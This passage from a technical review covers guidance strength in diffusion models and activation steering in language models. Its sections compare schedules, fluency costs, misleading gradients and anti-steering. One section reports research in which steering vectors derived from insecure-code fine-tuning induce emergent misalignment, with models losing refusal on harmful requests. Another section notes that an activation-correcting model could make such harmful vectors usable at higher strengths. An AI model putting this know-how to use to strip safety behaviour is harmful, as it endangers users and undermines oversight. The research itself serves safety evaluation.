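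Averaging the reciprocal of the classifier probability gives the most weight to pictures that barely resemble the wanted class. A picture with a probability of 0.9 contributes 1.1 to the average, and one with 0.01 contributes 100. For a condition that applies to one picture in a thousand, the unguided average is exactly 1,000, even if the classifier is almost certain about most samples.

Suppose that guidance raises one sample's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowers another's from 0.5 to 0.3. The average reciprocal of the probabilities falls from 51 to 6.7, a large improvement by this measure, even though the average probability drops from 0.255 to 0.2. The theorem is therefore mainly about reducing the worst failures.

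Jiao and colleagues compared guided and unguided samples from the same starting noise, using a one-dimensional mixture and 20 pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In both cases the average improved as the guidance scale γ rose. But at every scale they tried, some samples ended with a lower classifier probability than their unguided counterparts, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

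### Changing the scale during sampling

If early guidance removes modes and late guidance removes detail, one remedy is to concentrate guidance in the middle of sampling. In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed *limited-interval guidance*, which applies guidance only within a chosen range of noise levels and uses plain conditional sampling elsewhere. Other schedules change γ gradually.

Jin and colleagues compared several schedules at a nominal γ of 9, with ten network evaluations per picture. Constant guidance had an FID of 39.0. Limited-interval guidance reduced it to 28.4, and their schedule, which rises linearly to the middle and falls again, reduced it to 30.3. Their schedule did best on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences between pictures, scoring 0.93 against 0.72 for the interval and 0.22 for constant guidance. At γ = 3, varying the guidance gained little. Constant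 guidance had an FID of 28.3, their schedule 27.9 and the interval 30.5. Doubling the number of evaluations at γ = 9 lowered the FID of constant guidance to 29.1, so its poor result with ten evaluations came largely from steps that were too coarse for such strong guidance.

Jiang and Ma derive a schedule from their integral:

γ(t) = 1 + C(γ̄ − 1) · (1 − ᾱₜ)√ᾱₜ / β(t)

Dividing by β(t) offsets the extra weight of the noisy steps. The factor √ᾱₜ reduces guidance where the picture contains little signal, and 1 − ᾱₜ reduces it near the end, where small errors in the network's noise estimate become large errors in the score. The constant C keeps the total guidance equal to that of a constant scale γ̄. The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight evaluations per picture. Here the Vendi score estimates the effective number of different pictures in a set of 16.

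| Schedule | FID, γ̄ = 7 | Vendi, γ̄ = 7 | FID, γ̄ = 23 | Vendi, γ̄ = 23 | ImageReward, γ̄ = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 67.7 | 5.40 | 82.3 | 5.67 | −0.33 |
| Limited interval | 70.8 | 5.95 | 110.9 | 6.80 | −0.99 |
| Beta-shaped curve | 68.1 | 5.44 | 85.4 | 5.57 | −0.24 |
| Jiang and Ma's | 67.9 | 5.71 | 74.5 | 5.24 | 0.03 |

These FIDs come from only 1,000 images, so they aren't comparable with those in the founding papers. At γ̄ = 7, the new schedule gives about 6 per cent more diversity than a constant scale at nearly the same FID. Its advantage is large only at extreme scales.

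Limited-interval guidance does well in Jin and colleagues' test but badly in Jiang and Ma's, probably because the total amount of guidance differs. Jiang and Ma equalise the total, so a nominal scale of 7 becomes 11 inside the interval and 23 becomes almost 38. In Jin and colleagues' test, the interval pictures had much less saturated colours than those made with constant guidance, which suggests that they received less guidance overall. If so, part of the interval's benefit came from guiding less.

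A diversity score has to be read together with a quality score. In the table, limited-interval guidance at γ̄ = 23 has the highest Vendi score but the worst pictures. Jiang and Ma explain that distorted colours and broken shapes make pictures differ from one another without adding meaningful variety. With constant guidance, the Vendi score falls from 6.54 at γ = 3 to 5.18 at γ = 11, then rises again as the pictures deteriorate.

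Karras and colleagues introduced *autoguidance* in 2024. It keeps the extrapolation but replaces the unconditional model with a weaker version of the main one. If both versions receive the same condition, the difference between their predictions reflects the weaker one's errors rather than what separates one class from the rest. Pfrommer and colleagues think their model also covers this case, with the single Gaussian representing the weaker model. They also suggest that ordinary guidance may become less useful as unconditional models improve.

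### The same trade-off in text

In *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, Buzzard (2025) found a similar pattern in a small text diffusion model that paraphrases questions. Unlike masked diffusion models, this model adds Gaussian noise to *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens, and converts the final vectors to the nearest tokens. Classifier-free guidance therefore works much as it does for images. Buzzard measured quality with BLEU, the overlap in word sequences with a reference paraphrase, and diversity with self-BLEU, the overlap among five outputs for the same question, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity.

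Raising γ from 0.75 to 1 increased BLEU from 25.8 to 28.9 and self-BLEU from 44 to 55. Above γ = 1, quality kept rising until γ = 2.5 and then fell, while diversity declined. When asked to paraphrase a question about a lost Gmail password, the model gave five different and mostly garbled questions at γ = 0.5. At γ = 2.5, three of its five questions were identical.

Discrete tokens create a problem that images don't have. Near the end of sampling, the conditional and unconditional predictions for a position often lie close to the same token's embedding. The difference between them is then mostly error, and guidance multiplies it. Buzzard therefore reduced the scale linearly to zero during sampling. This allowed a higher starting scale and raised the maximum quality, which was reached with a starting scale of 4, but it didn't beat constant guidance at every level of diversity.

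Guidance improved quality little when another method had already narrowed the output. Moving every vector to its nearest token at each step raised BLEU from 28.9 to 34.2 without guidance, and self-BLEU from 55 to 78. Adding guidance at γ = 3 then raised BLEU by only 0.6 points, but self-BLEU by another 10. The evidence comes from one dataset and a model that took three hours to train, and Buzzard gave the model the correct length of each answer, which inflates the quality scores. The comparisons between scales are more informative than the scores, since the model was given the correct lengths in every setting.

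## How steering strength affects fluency and diversity in language models

At a language model's last layer, steering follows the same formula as the tilted distribution. The matrix that turns the final activation h into logits has one row wᵢ for each token, so token i has the logit wᵢ·h, leaving out a normalisation step that most models apply first. Adding αv to h changes that logit by αaᵢ, where aᵢ = wᵢ·v is the token's alignment with the steering vector. After the softmax,

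P_α(i) = P(i) exp(α aᵢ) / Σⱼ P(j) exp(α aⱼ)

Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(α aᵢ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For a single token, this is a tilt with exp(aᵢ) in place of p(c|x) and α in place of γ.

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, A, B and C, whose alignments with v are 0, 1 and 2:

| α | A | B | C | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
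| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.3 |

As α increases, B's probability rises and then falls, even though B is more aligned with v than A is. A token's probability rises only while its alignment is above the current probability-weighted average. That average starts at 0.7 and grows as probability moves toward C. At α = 0.46 it reaches 1, which is B's alignment, and B's probability begins to fall.

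The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would be just as hard to predict. It also rises before it falls, because a mild push toward rarer tokens evens out the distribution and a stronger one narrows it.

### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, ICML 2026) proves that the same pattern holds for larger vocabularies when v is a mean difference. The proof uses a model with no layers, in which each context has its own freely chosen vector and a matrix converts that vector into logits. It assumes that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. A token's alignment with v then equals, up to a constant, what the paper calls the token's log-odds, which is its average log-probability after contexts with the wanted concept minus its average log-probability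 after the contrasting contexts.

The theorems also assume a simplified language in which every concept is a separate set of tokens, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely to follow tokens from its own concept than tokens from any other. Uppercase and lowercase letters could satisfy these conditions, but honesty could not, because no list of words makes an answer honest.

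Under these assumptions, every token except those with the highest or lowest log-odds has a single peak, as B does. Tokens of the target concept peak at a larger α than all others. There is therefore a range of strengths in which wanted tokens are still gaining and unwanted ones are already fading. Beyond it, probability piles up on the few tokens with the highest log-odds. The average probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve. Concepts with no extreme tokens disappear when α is very large. (The paper's text has them returning to their unsteered probability, but its formula gives zero.)

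The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average of −log P over the tokens of ordinary text. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × (average variance of the log-odds)

In the three-token example the variance is 0.61, so the increase is about 0.003 at α = 0.1 and four times that at α = 0.2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always degrades the model's overall performance. This follows from the assumption of perfect training, since no change can improve a perfect predictor of the training text. Users' answers don't necessarily get worse, though, because an operator who steers wants something other than typical text.

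Real transformers normalise the final activation, so when the steering strength is high enough that αv is much longer than h, the normalised activation depends only on v. The model then gives the same next-token distribution whatever the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off. In classifier-free guidance, by contrast, a larger γ strengthens the prompt's influence.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. The single peaks appeared across models and concepts. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at the extremes. The S-curve prediction was less reliable. For some layers and concepts, a full stop or dash became the most likely token, and the text degenerated before the concept could become prominent.

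The theory also predicts the shape of these curves better than it predicts which tokens will dominate. The tokens that dominated at large α were the ones with extreme log-odds when steering was applied at the last layer, but generally not when it was applied at intermediate layers. An operator therefore still has to search for α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which output collapses, then searching below it for the strength that gives the largest effect while keeping cross-entropy under a set limit.

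### Diversity across many answers

A next-token distribution doesn't show whether a hundred answers resemble one another. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured this resemblance because they wanted steered models to write varied examples of bad behaviour for training detectors. The examples covered sycophancy, toxicity, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source document. They steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, using four ways of computing the vector and ten strengths, and generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 100 prompts in each setting.

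The study measured variety of vocabulary within each answer separately from variety across the whole set of answers. One measure of variety across the set was how far a compression program could shrink it, since repetitive text compresses well. Set-level diversity fell as steering strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, with correlations between the two as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where diversity rose with strength (+0.73). Diversity within single answers fell less, and hardly at all for two behaviours, so someone reading answers one at a time would miss most of the loss.

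A correlation measures how steadily diversity falls, not how much. Answer length also complicates the comparison, because stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller model's answers and lengthened the larger one's. Cutting texts to a common length only partly removes length's effect on compression.

Deshpande and colleagues then trained detectors on the steered examples and compared them with detectors trained on prompted examples. Steering gave the better detector in 41 of 136 configurations (29 of 112 when steering at every layer and 12 of 24 when steering at one layer). None of the 41 involved toxicity. The best steered data beat prompting for the other three behaviours, but this compares the best of 28 or more attempts with a single prompting run. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the settings that produced the behaviour most strongly tended to produce worse training data. A combined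 score for success, coherence and diversity predicted detector quality more consistently, although the correlation was modest in the main experiment, at 0.49 or less.

Steering can also increase diversity. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) generated training texts in eleven languages, including Amharic and Maltese. One of their vectors was the mean activation for the target language minus the mean for the others. They built another by contrasting human-written text with the same text after machine translation into another language and back. Adding either vector about a fifth of the way through the network consistently made the generated texts more varied, and classifiers trained on them often did better. Perhaps these vectors point from the model's usual phrasing toward less common text, as the mild push toward C did in the three-token example.

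The same experiments show that the effect of a given α varies widely between models. Llama models often repeated themselves or produced nothing at the upper end of a range of α values from 1 to 4, while Gemma 2 models remained stable at 100. Cegin and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma's larger activations and to built-in limits on its logits.

### What steering costs compared with prompting

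Summaries are useful for studying the damage steering causes because a reader can check them against the source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen models while they summarised chats, news and scientific papers. Above a strength of about 2, the models first invented facts that suited the steered property, more often for sentiment than for reading difficulty. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are more dangerous in practice because the text can still read well.

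Steering a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion weights toward toxicity substantially reduced the quality of its summaries at strengths above 1, but produced toxic text only at strengths of 2 or more. Larger models generally tolerated stronger steering.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 behaviours. As steering strength grew, the target trait strengthened and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell from the start. This later decline in the trait doesn't contradict the S-curve, which measures the probability of related tokens. Bas and Novak had a model judge whole answers, and an answer can be full of related words without expressing a personality.

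Averaged over all trials, the steered answers scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages may include steering strengths that no operator would choose. Results also varied widely by type of behaviour. Steering slightly beat prompting for personality traits, at 90.8 to 87.9, but scored far lower for impersonating public figures, at 51.4 to 89.1. A vector can strengthen a disposition, but it is a poor way to supply the biographical details needed to impersonate someone such as Marie Curie.

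Steering also damages reasoning. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. It steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Two Llama models answered 171 general-knowledge questions in styles such as "humorous" or "technical".

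| | 8B, prompted | 8B, steered | 70B, prompted | 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted style (0 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |

Sprejer and colleagues counted a response without a properly marked answer as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy comes from formatting errors. These errors still matter in practice if they keep a user from finding the answer.

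*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on four models. Prompting and fine-tuning were better at introducing a topic, whereas steering was better at reducing toxicity. All three steering methods were much less effective on instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, than on the base versions of the same models.

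Macocco and colleagues also warn against measuring fluency by perplexity. A text that repeats one phrase can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. The share of distinct words in a text agreed better than perplexity did with a language model's ratings of fluency, and those ratings agreed fairly well with human ones. Steering can also change the length of responses. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a compassion vector with a fixed coefficient of 4 or more lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to 1,000, while an honesty vector left their length unchanged.

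Combining prompting with steering helps if the prompt lets the operator steer less. With an encouraging prompt, Braun and colleagues needed a steering strength of 0.5 to shift sentiment in Gemma 12B, compared with about 1.5 for the same shift with steering alone. When Sprejer and colleagues added a prompt to Auto Steer, the 8B model's style score rose to 3.86, but coherence recovered only to 2.52.

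### Emergent misalignment from a steering vector

Incoherence can also make a harmful intervention look harmless. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow unsafe task, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could produce the same effect without changing the steered model's weights.

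They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers. Then they ran the original and the copy on the same requests, without the answers, and subtracted the original's activations from the copy's. Averaging the differences over each request's tokens and then over all requests gave one vector per layer. They added these vectors to a few middle layers of the original model with α = 3, while it processed the prompt and generated the first three tokens.

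The test consisted of 613 harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model rated it harmful and scored its coherence above 50 out of 100. The unmodified models gave such answers to at most 4.3 per cent of requests.

| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
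| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6% | 20.4% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

The steered models did worse than the fine-tuned ones in every comparison, and their harmful answers contained less stray programming content. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rates of misaligned answers in Qwen3.5-27B. A vector from secure code produced no misaligned answers, and nearly all its outputs were coherent. But Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to equal length, so weaker steering may partly explain the secure-code result.

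To study strength, they steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and used the 313 StrongREJECT requests:

| α | Misaligned answers | Mean coherence | Answers above the coherence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 94.05 | 313 |
| 3 | 12.8% | 26.43 | 63 |
| 5 | 0% | 4.30 | 4 |

The rate of misaligned answers peaked at 37.4 per cent at α = 2.5. At α = 5 the model had stopped producing language, and Cao and colleagues give an example output that is little more than formatting markers. Counting only misaligned answers would make α = 5 look like the safest setting, so a safety evaluation of a steered model has to report coherence alongside the rate of harm.

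The evidence that steering is worse than fine-tuning is weaker than it appears in the table. For Qwen3.5-27B, the main test used the layers that showed the highest misalignment on StrongREJECT among those tried, an advantage the fine-tuned model didn't have. The paper's comparison of layers also reports 33.5 per cent for the same layers and strength, ten points more than in the main test. Both benchmarks consist of direct requests for harmful help, so they measure loss of refusal. They don't cover hostile or deceptive answers to innocent questions, which are part of emergent misalignment in the original sense.

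### Where the parallel with images stops

As with image guidance, steering works best at moderate strengths, and stronger steering usually makes outputs more alike. But steering usually makes individual texts worse, while guidance improves individual images. Modern language models already write fluently, so steering has little to improve, and in Bas and Novak's tests coherence began to fall even at the lowest strengths.

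The mathematical parallel with diffusion guidance is exact only for one token at the last layer. When steering happens at an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform its effect in ways that no simple formula captures. Even at the last layer, tilting each token's distribution in turn is not equivalent to tilting the distribution over whole texts. High strength also causes different kinds of failure in language models than in diffusion models, because each repeated phrase in a text can make the next repetition more likely.

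Researchers have recently built a substitute for the term that keeps guided images plausible, which steering lacks.

### A diffusion model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it read web text. They call it a *Generative Latent Prior*, or GLP. It learns which activations are normal, and it can pull steered activations back when they go off-manifold, meaning that they no longer resemble any the model meets in ordinary use. The procedure comes from an image-editing method called SDEdit:

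1. Add the steering vector as usual, h′ = h + αv.
2. Standardise each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Mix the result with Gaussian noise ε in equal parts, z = ½h′ + ½ε.
4. Remove the noise with the GLP in 20 steps.
5. Undo the standardisation and let the language model continue.

The noise blurs the details that make the activation abnormal, and the GLP fills in normal ones. If activations were Gaussian and the denoising perfect, a change along a direction in which they have standard deviation s would be multiplied on average by s/√(s² + 1), so 71 per cent of it would remain for s = 1 but only 10 per cent for s = 0.1. The procedure thus preserves most of a change in directions where activations normally vary widely and removes nearly all of it where they vary little.

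Luo and colleagues applied this to 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three personality traits and positive sentiment. In each case they got a stronger effect at the same fluency. For an "evil" persona, they could raise α from 2 to 3 without lowering the fluency score, but that score was only 34 out of 100, and the sample answers barely make sense. The GLP helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. Larger GLPs worked better, and each 60-fold increase in compute halved the gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum.

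The correction also has drawbacks. Passing unsteered activations through the GLP raised the language model's loss by 0.05, and by 0.09 in an instruction-tuned version. The GLP processes each token separately, without using the prompt, so it may return an activation that is normal in general but wrong for the sentence. The GLP for the 8-billion-weight Llama has 3.4 billion weights, so running it for 20 steps per token takes roughly eight times the arithmetic of the language model. *UniSteer* (2026) also uses partial noising, but its model takes a written description of the wanted behaviour, so it can steer as well as correct.

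Restoring fluency doesn't make an intervention safe. A GLP moves activations toward ordinary ones regardless of the vector's purpose, so it could make a harmful vector like Cao and colleagues' usable at higher strengths.

### Steering a random share of the tokens

Steering less often is a remedy that needs much less compute. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) add αv to each token's activation with probability p. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95 per cent of the toxicity reduction of steering them all. For inducing fear or sadness, steering 70 per cent of the tokens achieved over 75 per cent of the full effect. Making one random choice for a whole opening stretch of text, instead of one per token, worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, both perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens.

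The best value of α rose as p fell, so frequency and strength partly substitute for each other. The main comparisons kept α fixed, so they don't show whether the random gaps in steering matter or only the smaller total amount of steering. In the three-token example, steering half the time at α = 3 gives C an average probability of 0.56 and leaves 2.7 effective tokens. Steering every time at α = 1.1 gives C the same probability and leaves 2.6. At least in this simple case, an operator could get nearly the same result by steering every time with a lower α.

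## When the steering signal points in the wrong direction

Lowering the steering strength limits the damage to the text, but it doesn't help when the direction is wrong. Following a classifier's gradient can raise the classifier's score without producing the intended attribute, and a fixed vector can push the model away from the intended behaviour on some inputs.

### Accurate classifiers with misleading gradients

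Training rewards a classifier for its outputs, whereas guidance uses its slopes, and good outputs don't guarantee good slopes. Take a classifier of a single number h whose log-odds for the wanted class are 2h, and add a tiny ripple:

r(h) = 2h + 0.01 sin(1000h)

The ripple changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point, so accuracy and training loss hardly change. But the slope is now 2 + 10 cos(1000h), which ranges from −8 to 12 and is negative at about 44 per cent of points. A sampler that climbed this slope in small steps would stop at the nearest crest after gaining almost nothing.

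*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) raises this problem for diffusion models. It cites a 2020 proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy.

Adversarial attacks exploit the same weakness. Ho and Salimans suspected that classifier guidance might also fool the image classifiers behind FID and the Inception Score, the metrics researchers use to score it. The similar gains from classifier-free guidance don't rule this out.

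### Training on attacked images

As a remedy, Kawar and colleagues propose making the training loss depend on the classifier's gradients. For each noisy training image, they follow the gradient toward a wrong answer for up to seven small steps, stopping as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. They then train the classifier to give the altered image its correct label. If a ripple lets these steps fool the classifier, the loss rises, so training tends to remove the ripple. Earlier researchers had found that the gradients of such *robust* classifiers highlight features that people associate with the class.

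Kawar and colleagues guided the same ImageNet diffusion model with either a robust classifier or Dhariwal and Nichol's ordinary one, which was trained on noisy images but not on adversarial examples.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

People also compared 200 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in each pair made from the same random seed. Of their 5,018 answers, 40.4 per cent favoured the picture guided by the robust classifier, 32.4 per cent favoured the one guided by the ordinary classifier, and the rest favoured neither.

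The ordinary classifier lowered FID by almost three points, and attack training lowered it by only another 0.12. Some of the gain in precision may come from stronger guidance, because the robust classifier worked best at a guidance scale of 1 and the ordinary one at 0.5. Misleading gradients therefore seem to be a modest problem for classifiers trained on noisy images.

### How noise protects a classifier

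Noise smooths a classifier. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, show why guidance without noise training is more exposed to misleading gradients. This kind of guidance estimates the clean image from the noisy one with Tweedie's formula and passes the estimate to an off-the-shelf classifier. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss lies between 0 and C, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ can't be steeper than

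C √(2/π) / σ

however jagged the original loss is. For C = 1, the limit is 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and 80 at σ = 0.01. In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 averages the ripple away and leaves a slope of 2. A network trained on noisy images only approximates this average, and the protection weakens toward the end of sampling, when little noise remains.

When a classifier hasn't been trained on noisy images, a falling loss is poor evidence that its guidance is working. Shen and colleagues used a classifier trained on clean images to guide a diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird", and the loss fell low even in a run that failed. They also compared this classifier with a noise-trained one by following each one's gradient for 1,000 steps from random backgrounds, without a diffusion model. Only the noise-trained classifier produced images that resembled the target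 birds. Averaging the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the estimated image reduced the problem.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured how quickly such classifiers fail. They trained a small network on clean photographs of faces to recognise one attribute, then added noise in 400 steps. Its accuracy fell to chance before a quarter of the steps. Giving it the estimated clean image made it accurate again, but its gradients were still less stable than those of a noise-trained classifier. Vaeth and colleagues measured instability as

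S = ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖ / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

where gₜ is the gradient at the noisy image xₜ, and both images contain the same noise in slightly different amounts. A long moving average of the gradients lowered S to about the level of the noise-trained classifier, especially in the first half of the noising process.

A developer can compute S before generating any pictures. But a gradient that is consistently wrong also has a low S, and a moving average lowers S whether or not it makes the gradients more accurate.

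### Overconfident classifiers

Guidance can also fade too early, because the gradient of log q shrinks as the classifier's probability q nears 1. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) found that the classifier's confidence was near-perfect through most of the sampling process for the top quarter of samples.

They tested several corrections on ImageNet, with 10,000 pictures per run. The mildest correction weights each picture in a batch in proportion to q^(−0.2), so a picture with q = 0.1 counts about 1.6 times as much as one with q = 0.9. Giving confident predictions less weight lowered FID from 5.34 to 5.28. A penalty that pulls the classifier's output toward a nearly uniform distribution lowered it further, to 5.12. The penalty keeps the gradient from vanishing because it pushes pictures the classifier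 is very confident about back toward uncertainty.

Unlike these two corrections, *calibration* changes the classifier itself, so that, for example, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Javid and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with an extra loss meant to do this, and FID fell from 6.15 to 5.94, but better calibration may not be the reason. As written, the loss averages the gap between each prediction's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Unless the smoothing constant in the formula is large, full confidence minimises this average whenever the classifier is right more than half the time, so the loss can reward overconfidence.

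### From images to language-model activations

Gradients can also mislead when steering text. In PPLM, following the gradient without restraint raised the attribute score but made the text improbable. K-Steering's small classifiers have less capacity than a deep image network for the small, irregular variations in output that distort gradients. However, ordinary training on labelled activations does nothing to remove the variations they do have.

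Using raw logits adds another risk. Adding the same amount to all K logits doesn't change the softmax output, so a classifier trained through a softmax can include an arbitrary function g(h) in every logit without losing accuracy. If an operator names both behaviours to encourage and behaviours to discourage, g cancels out of K-Steering's loss. If the operator names only behaviours to encourage, the gradient of g remains and can push the activation in an irrelevant direction.

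Smoothness alone doesn't make a classifier good for steering. Linear probes are smooth, but the best detectors of truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's tests steered less well than the mean difference. A classifier learns which activations accompany a behaviour, but steering depends on how later layers respond to a changed activation.

The same experiments suggest that noise training might still help. If the activations in each class are Gaussian with covariance Σ, adding noise of variance s² changes the covariance to Σ + s²I. The best linear classifier then points along

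(Σ + s²I)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested, with s² in place of λ. More noise moves the classifier toward the mean difference, and so toward the directions that steered best. This evidence is indirect and comes from linear probes. A direct test is needed to measure how often a non-linear classifier's gradient points in the wrong direction on activations, with independent raters judging whether the text improves along with the score.

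### Inputs that respond the wrong way

Steering with a fixed vector uses no score while the model runs, so it cannot exploit one. Its typical failure is *anti-steering*, where it shifts the model's behaviour on a particular input in the opposite direction to the one intended. Braun measures this with multiple-choice questions. Let m be the logit of the answer that shows the wanted behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. An input is anti-steerable if m is lower with steering than without it.

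Braun reports that Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the reliability of steering depended heavily on the behaviour, that some behaviours didn't respond to steering, and that vectors worked less well when the prompts changed.

Braun's tests covered 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 500 held-out questions for each. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour, so the average effect can be positive even when many answers move the wrong way.

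Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or examples of the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet every kind of prompt left between 29 and 43 per cent of inputs anti-steerable, and behaviours that steered badly with one kind generally did so with the others. Results for individual questions agreed much less across prompt types, and some pairs of vectors had negatively correlated effects, so whether a question is anti-steerable depends partly on the vector.

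### Predicting which behaviours a vector can steer

Besides the alignment of the pair differences, Braun found a second useful predictor in the activations that produce the vector: how well the wanted and unwanted activations separate along it, measured by

d′ = |difference of the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

A higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

The alignment between pair differences is useful for comparing behaviours, but not for comparing kinds of prompt. Adding instructions to the prompts made the differences much more alike, and ten pairs were then often enough for a stable vector, but the resulting vectors steered no better.

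Braun also reports that linear classifiers could separate the wanted from the unwanted activations almost completely, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because each classifier had 1,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples it was trained on, whatever their labels.

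Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Steerability is the rate at which the average m rises with α. The correlation between the two was 0.76, so SNR accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets or between layers.

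To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known true direction. SNR had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. Sampling error is one reason. With n independent examples in each group, the error in the mean difference has an expected squared length of (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)/n, so a low SNR means a noisier vector. But this can't be the main problem in real models, because for most of Braun's behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs.

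Vector length may also inflate the correlation. A longer vector has a higher SNR, and it shifts activations further at the same α unless the experimenter rescales it. The SNR describes a whole dataset, so an operator can use it to spot a behaviour unsuitable for steering, but not to predict which inputs steering will fail on.

### Directions to which the model overreacts

SNR doesn't account for how later layers respond to the steering vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measures that response through the curvature of a loss, −log p for a token that would begin the wanted answer, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". The paper averages the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector over 12 prompts. The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the *sharp* directions, along which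 the loss curves most.

The study covered three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, four tasks, and three layers per model and task, for a total of 36 conditions. In each condition, scaling up the part of the CAA vector that lay in the 15 sharpest directions and steering with it alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs.

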